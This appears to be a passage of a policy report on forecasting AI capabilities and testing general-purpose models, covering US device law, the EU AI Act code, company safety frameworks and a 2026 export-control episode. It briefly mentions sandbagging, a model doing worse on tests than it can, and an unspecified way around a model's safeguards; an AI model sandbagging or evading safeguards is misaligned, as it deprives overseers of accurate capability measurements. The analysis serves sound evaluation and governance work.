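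Token limits made earlier forecasts too low, but a higher limit cannot explain why Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. It exceeded AISI's trend with the same 2.5-million-token limit as the older models. For The Last Ones, Epoch AI also used only results at 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which had stopped improving well before its lower limit.

### Tests that have run out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the highest achievable score that the benchmark no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a study that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. The highest achievable score can be well below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspected that the highest achievable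 score was even lower than the roughly 95% this implies.

Small benchmarks quickly lose their usefulness as models improve. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, another security test, two models with true success rates of 95% and 99% would differ by fewer than two tasks on average, although the weaker one fails five times as often. AISI's time horizons have a similar weakness because they depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview's perfect record on these, completing five every time and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore could not tell how far above trend either model was.

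In the spring of 2026, scores were already close to the maximum on many of the tests that people first used to compare these two models, which hid part of the difference between them. The gap became clear only with ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A new test can make progress look more sudden than it was, because improvements from several releases that earlier tests missed show up all at once.

Running older models on a new test helps show when a skill improved. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, so most of the gain came between those two models. Zero Energy is less informative because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and it might have been one step from success or far from it. Results for each stage of the attack would show how close it came.

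### What forecasters could have seen coming

The completion of The Last Ones was probably the most foreseeable surprise in computer security. Opus 4.6 got halfway on average, models progressed steadily with more tokens, and each new generation got further. A forecaster with those results in February 2026 should have expected some model to finish within the year, though perhaps not by April.

The rise in working exploits was partly foreseeable. Opus 4.6 had already produced them on rare occasions, and it could trigger flaws, so it could already do the earlier stages. But researchers could not estimate how fast the success rate would grow from one low figure. They would have had to run hundreds of attempts on several earlier models, or fine-tune those models on exploits, as Snell and colleagues did with other tasks.

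Forecasters had much less chance of predicting the skills of the first reasoning models of early 2025, because the patterns that the transcript judges relied on no longer held under a new kind of training. Skill with old ciphers was hard to forecast because hardly anyone was recording the earlier scores that a forecast needs.

The seven-month lead is the hardest part to explain. Harsh scoring can't explain all of it, because the lead also appears on tests that give partial credit. Token limits don't explain it either, since older models had the same ones. The rest probably comes from how Anthropic built and trained the model, including changes between the early version and the one it released in April. Anthropic's staff could see scores rise between those versions, while outsiders could only extrapolate a straight line from earlier models' results.

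## Should a model be tested only for its intended use?

A model with Mythos Preview's security skills arrived about seven months earlier than the trend line predicted. Since forecasts can be wrong by that much, developers and governments also have to test what models can do, but a general-purpose model can do far more than anyone could test. Product law already narrows what has to be tested by having the maker state what a product is for, then show that it is safe and works for that use.

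### How US law decides what a medical device is

In the United States, whether something is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. The law covers articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to change how the body works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them. Its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The app is not a medical device if its maker sells it as an ordinary torch, but the same program becomes one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients. The phone's manufacturer has no duties in either case, as long as it doesn't market the phone for medical use.

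Intended use also determines what to test. A company that sells software for detecting irregular heartbeats has to show that the software detects them in the patients it is meant for, but not how it performs on illnesses the company makes no claims about.

Sellers can't avoid regulation simply by not mentioning a use. The current federal rule, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), refers to the seller's "objective intent", which officials can infer from what the seller says, how the product is designed, or the seller's knowledge that people use it for something unadvertised. The law firm Sidley (2021) points out that the FDA can therefore treat a product as a medical device even if the seller has never made a medical claim. But if a device is already lawfully on the market, its maker's knowledge that doctors use it for something else doesn't by itself create a new intended use.

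This wording raises an awkward question about chatbots, because their developers know that people ask them about symptoms, and the exception wouldn't protect a product that was never authorised as a device. But the FDA has so far taken a narrower view of the underlying models. Its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) states that developers do not generally intend such models as medical devices, though a medical product that another company builds on one can be a device.

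The agency also admits that a flexible model makes intended use harder to define. A model trained to find tumours in one kind of tissue might also work on others, and a chatbot can offer diagnoses across many specialties. If a product's intended use is unclear, the FDA can't easily decide how risky the product is or which rules apply. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists this uncertainty among the risks the agency raised again in August 2026.

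The FDA's August document, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for comments and sets no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, not the general model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily send the FDA information about the model, and device makers could cite that information with permission.

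*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the proposed tests, which draw on how doctors are trained. A product would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. It might then run silently alongside real doctors, or work with people acting as patients, and undergo further tests after release. The tests would still depend on the product's intended use. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so nobody yet knows how well these tests work for generative AI.

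### Purpose and capability in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases one set of duties on purpose and another on capability. The duties based on purpose apply to AI systems, meaning finished products. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software for screening job applicants, for example, generally counts as high-risk because of its purpose. Its provider must consider the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

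A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Similarly, under the American device rule, a distributor who intends a new use for a product must label it for that use.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer brings them to market. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which means roughly that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do widespread harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties apply even if the developer says the model is only for office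 work.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act allows the Commission to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which follow a separate timetable.

### What the code of practice requires

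The Act doesn't specify how to carry out an evaluation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Commission filled this gap with a voluntary code of practice, released on 10 July 2025. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

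Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their tests for each risk must include open-ended exploration to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This goes well beyond testing for an intended use, but it does not cover everything a model can do, because the exploration is meant to help the company understand a risk it has already identified. A new skill that threatens one profession or makes one kind of fraud easier may never qualify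 as a systemic risk, in which case nobody would have to look for it.

The code lets a developer skip some of the work of assessing a new model if it resembles one that has already passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general ability or on benchmarks specific to the risk, and the developer must foresee no new way for the harm to occur. Requiring both kinds of benchmark is sensible, because a check of general ability alone could have missed GPT-6 Cyber's advantage over Astra at writing exploits.

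### How three companies choose their risks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to test before releasing a model. All three companies start with a serious harm and work back to the skill a model would need to cause it, rather than starting with the model's intended use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most explicit criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability only if

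- it can describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm
- it can measure the capability
- the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars
- the harm was not possible in the same way with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy

Three areas met all five conditions in April 2025: biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also listed "research categories", areas that didn't meet the conditions but it wanted to study further. One is sandbagging, when a model does worse on a test than it could.

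The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. It set none for cyberattacks, which the company kept under investigation, yet Mythos Preview surprised people most in that field. Anthropic had still tested the model's security skills extensively, and it chose not to release the model to the public. A field can therefore get careful attention without a formal threshold, but the decision then rests on the company's judgement at the time, with no published threshold to compare it against.

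Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. To set them, the company identifies the ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum capability each would require. The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and includes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

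The companies' lists all include biological weapons and AI research, but they differ on persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, which also described a process for finding "unknown unknowns". OpenAI (2025) still mentioned persuasion and this process in a February update for the Paris AI summit. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and did not make it a research category. Anthropic had left persuasion out because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Google added manipulation in September 2025.

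OpenAI said it made the change mainly because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems needed solutions across society rather than in one company's models. It said it would rely instead on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and work to help people trace where content comes from. Fortune (2025) reports that experts were divided over the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

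The argument about severity is reasonable. Most of the change in attitudes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded after five to ten months, and it is hard to trace a path from a persuasive chatbot to thousands of deaths. But this is a better reason to forgo special safeguards than to leave persuasion out of pre-release tests. A ban on campaigning doesn't show how persuasive a model has become. OpenAI says it still studies persuasion, but it no longer uses the results in the process that can hold back a model. It has also signed the EU code, so it has agreed to assess persuasion risk in Europe even though its own framework leaves it out.

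The framework can work as intended when a field is on the list. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level of security capability in September 2026. That level is for models that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. OpenAI had defined the level more than a year earlier, before any model could do this.

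### The US action of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

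Both models are general-purpose, and Fable 5 has safeguards to keep the public from using the security skills it shares with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not explain the danger in detail, but officials said they had learned of a way around those safeguards. In a later statement reported by MLex (2026), Anthropic attributed the discovery to researchers at Amazon. If Anthropic's account is right, the government acted on what the model could do once someone got past its safeguards, regardless of what Anthropic was selling it for.

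Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and unlocked the security skills in only one case. It also believed the same method would get similar results from other public models, including GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of leading models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

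Some observers suspected a political motive behind the order. In February, President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the Pentagon later declared the company a supply-chain risk. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that the company had supplied the legal case for the order and "called it a brand". His criticism resembles device law, where a seller's own statements are evidence of what a product is for.

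The government withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled product reaches people who shouldn't have it. Fable 5 returned gradually from 1 July, and Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to organisations in the US.

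The reversal also fits the view that the concern was capability, since better safeguards made the security skills harder to reach without changing either model's intended use. But the government published no test result or threshold, so nobody outside it could check whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models that stayed on sale, and other developers could not tell what would get their models withdrawn. A government that wants to regulate capability has to measure it the same way for every company.

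### The case for testing intended uses

A test of one use can closely match real conditions. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records can try it on its own records and have its doctors check the summaries. General tests are often a poor substitute. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices had access to a model that had outscored most virologists on written questions, but they completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without it. Anyone deciding whether to use that model in a teaching laboratory would have learned much more from the trial than from the written questions.

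Testing for intended use also makes it clear who is responsible. A company that promises its product will detect irregular heartbeats has to show that it does. If a phone maker had to test every medical app that might run on its phones, it would either block most of them or test them badly. Similarly, a company selling to a hospital can learn about its patients, staff and procedures, which the developer of a general model can't know.

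An intended use also gives the tester a standard for passing. If a device's job is to detect irregular heartbeats, an engineer can decide in advance how many it may miss. Lenz criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how makers of generative devices should define such requirements, and thinks the agency should have settled this before discussing risks and tests. The requirements are even harder to define for a model with no particular job.

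Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) also argued, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, that "general ability" may not be a coherent thing to test. They examined how benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, were used to measure general progress in vision and language. Any such benchmark is finite and reflects its creators' choices, so a high score shows skill at those tasks rather than general ability. Raji and colleagues recommended tying tests to specific tasks and contexts.

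This is a strong objection to calling a model generally safe because it passed a broad test, but a weaker objection to using a general score for prediction. A score can be useful without measuring one real ability. In Zhu's study, an average of other benchmark scores predicted the score on a hidden benchmark fairly well. The objection still applies in fields unlike any that the benchmarks cover, because nobody knows how well the score predicts performance there.

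### What tests of intended use miss

The most obvious weakness of testing a model only for its intended use is that the tests miss skills nobody intended. If Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview only as an assistant for programming and office work, it would probably have released the model without knowing how well it could attack a web browser. Testing Meta's Code World Model only for programming would likewise have missed its skill with virology questions.

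Users of a general model also choose their own purposes. A heart monitor can do only a few things, so its maker's stated purpose is a good guide to how people will use it. But people can ask a chatbot for anything, and its developer may describe it only as "helpful". An intended use that broad doesn't help testers decide what to test. If the developer writes a narrower description to limit its own duties, many users will go beyond it from the start.

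Lists of serious risks solve part of this problem, because they apply whatever the developer intends. But they cover only risks that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's criteria require a plausible path to harm and a way to measure the capability, so a danger in an unfamiliar field can't be listed until somebody has described it and built a test for it. The criteria also require the harm to be sudden or irreversible, so attacks and accidents are more likely to qualify than damage that builds up slowly.

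Someone needs to be assigned to look for new fields in which models have become expert. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter warned that the Commission's AI Office had nobody assigned to follow frontier developments and assess what they meant for its work, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The first sign of an untargeted skill may well come from users, as when people began solving old ciphers in the autumn of 2026. The chapter encourages companies to watch for such signs after release, for example by following public forums, collecting feedback and analysing how people use the model while protecting their data.

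### A rule that combines both

A company selling a product for a particular use can test that use, while the developer of the underlying model looks for unintended skills. The developer can't run an eight-week laboratory trial in every field, so it needs a rule for deciding which fields warrant a full investigation.

Under one such rule, the developer runs short, cheap tests in as many fields as possible. It also uses the model's general capability score to predict its result in each field, based on how the two were related in earlier models. It then investigates in depth any field where the model is too likely to have crossed a danger threshold.

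Suppose the general score predicts a result of μ in some field, and earlier models' actual results differed from such predictions with a standard deviation of σ. If these differences, the residuals, follow a bell curve, the chance that the model exceeds a threshold T is

P(above threshold) = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In an invented case, the prediction is 150, the standard deviation is 5 and the threshold is 157. The threshold is then 1.4 standard deviations above the prediction, and the chance of exceeding it is about 8%.

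Whether 8% is too high depends on what is at stake. If an in-depth test costs c, and missing a model above the threshold would cost L on average, the test is worth doing when

P(above threshold) > c / L

This assumes that the test would reliably detect the skill and that the developer could then prevent the loss. If the test costs $500,000 and a miss would cost $5 million, the test is worth running only when the chance of that loss is above 10%. In the invented case, the chance is just below that limit, so the developer could skip the test, but several ordinary changes would reverse the decision.

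| Situation | Prediction | Standard deviation | Threshold | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 150 | 5 | 157 | 8% |
| Larger residuals | 150 | 8 | 157 | 19% |
| Much larger residuals | 150 | 10 | 157 | 24% |
| Dedicated training adds 6 points | 156 | 5 | 157 | 42% |
| A new tool adds 4 points | 154 | 5 | 157 | 27% |
| A safety margin of 2 points | 150 | 5 | 155 | 16% |

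Prediction errors will be larger in fields that have little in common with the general benchmarks, such as predicting which chemical reactions will work. The developer should therefore test these fields sooner, even if the prediction looks reassuring. A safety margin matters because a test may not reveal everything a model can do, which is one reason the EU code requires one.

Dedicated training makes the biggest difference in the table. It can raise the result in one field while leaving the general score almost unchanged, so a prediction based on models without such training will be too low. (If the earlier models had similar training, the prediction already includes its effect.) An outsider may not know whether the developer trained for the skill. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of it would combine the two cases:

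0.3 × 42% + 0.7 × 8% ≈ 18%

That is above the 10% limit, so uncertainty about the training is enough to justify the test. A developer that wants to avoid an expensive investigation would then have a reason to disclose what it trained the model to do.

A short test can also change the decision. Suppose it measures the skill with a standard error of 5 points, the same as the uncertainty in the prediction. The best estimate is then halfway between the prediction and the test result, and its standard deviation falls to about 3.5. If the model scores 158 on the test, the estimate rises to 154 and the chance of exceeding the threshold rises to about 20%. If it scores 150, the chance falls to about 2%. A short test could therefore be enough to decide many cases where the general score is inconclusive.

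For the worst dangers, the calculation is hardly needed. If missing a danger could cost $5 billion, a $500,000 test is worth doing whenever the chance of that danger exceeds 0.01%. No one can estimate a probability that small from the residuals of a few dozen models, and extreme residuals may be more common than a bell curve predicts. Developers should investigate biological weapons and cyberattacks in depth for every leading model, whatever its general score predicts. The calculation is more useful for the hundreds of fields in which a mistake would be serious but not catastrophic, such as forging documents or getting past a bank's identity checks.

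Small chances also add up over many fields. If a developer skips in-depth tests in 100 fields, each with an independent 1% chance that the model is above the threshold, the chance that at least one of them is above it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer could follow the rule correctly and still be surprised by the model's expertise in some field, so it should monitor how people use the model after release.

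The rule is harder to apply in fields where nobody has tested earlier models, because there are no past results from which to predict a new result or estimate the residuals. An expert also has to set a threshold by judging at what point the skill becomes dangerous. At first, the best a developer can do is let specialists from many professions try the model on their own work, turn anything surprising into a repeatable test, and run that test on older models as well.

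### Cost and access

Broad screening can be inexpensive. Song and colleagues used 100 short questions to estimate scores on tests of long tasks, at roughly a hundredth of the usual cost. In-depth tests take much more time and money, since they may involve building a simulated network or recruiting people for a trial. OpenAI's framework already divides testing in a similar way. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, and a group of senior staff can then request "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. OpenAI applies this division within its tracked categories, whereas the combined rule would use the same division to decide which other fields deserve attention.

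Outsiders can do little of this with the public version of a model, because its safeguards may block the questions they need to ask. The EU code therefore requires companies to give testing teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. A company that has searched properly but can't find a qualified outside tester may go ahead without one, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

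Outsiders also need to know how the developer trained the model, since that changes the prediction so much. Under the code, companies must describe their training methods and data to the AI Office and explain how the model differs from their earlier ones. The description is only high-level, and the public may see a summary at most. But a regulator could use it to ask whether the company had rewarded the model for tasks in a particular field. The answer would be more useful than the statement that the company did not "explicitly" train for them.

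### When to test again

A test result applies to a model with particular tools, instructions and computing power. OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement of a capability as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. It calls for a new assessment when a significant change makes the old one out of date, for example when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, releases its parameters or adds major features. Under the EU code, companies run light checks at points they choose in advance, which might depend on time, training compute, new tools or wider access.

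Fine-tuning needs particular care because it can change a model's ability in one field without changing its general score. In its framework, OpenAI assumes that a fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" danger level will not ordinarily need extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. That assumption is reasonable for a model that has learned a company's writing style, but would be risky for one that has practised security tasks and started just below the threshold. In the invented case, a gain of only 4 points raises the chance of crossing the threshold from 8% to 27%, so the developer should repeat at least the cheap tests in any field close to the new training examples.

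A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know when the model changes. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. Lenz notes that the agency's current rules require new checks when a maker changes a design, but a generative product might drift without any distinct change. Repeating the original tests on a schedule would show whether the product still does its intended job, but not what else the updated model had learned to do. Only the model's developer is well placed to find that out before the update reaches everyone.
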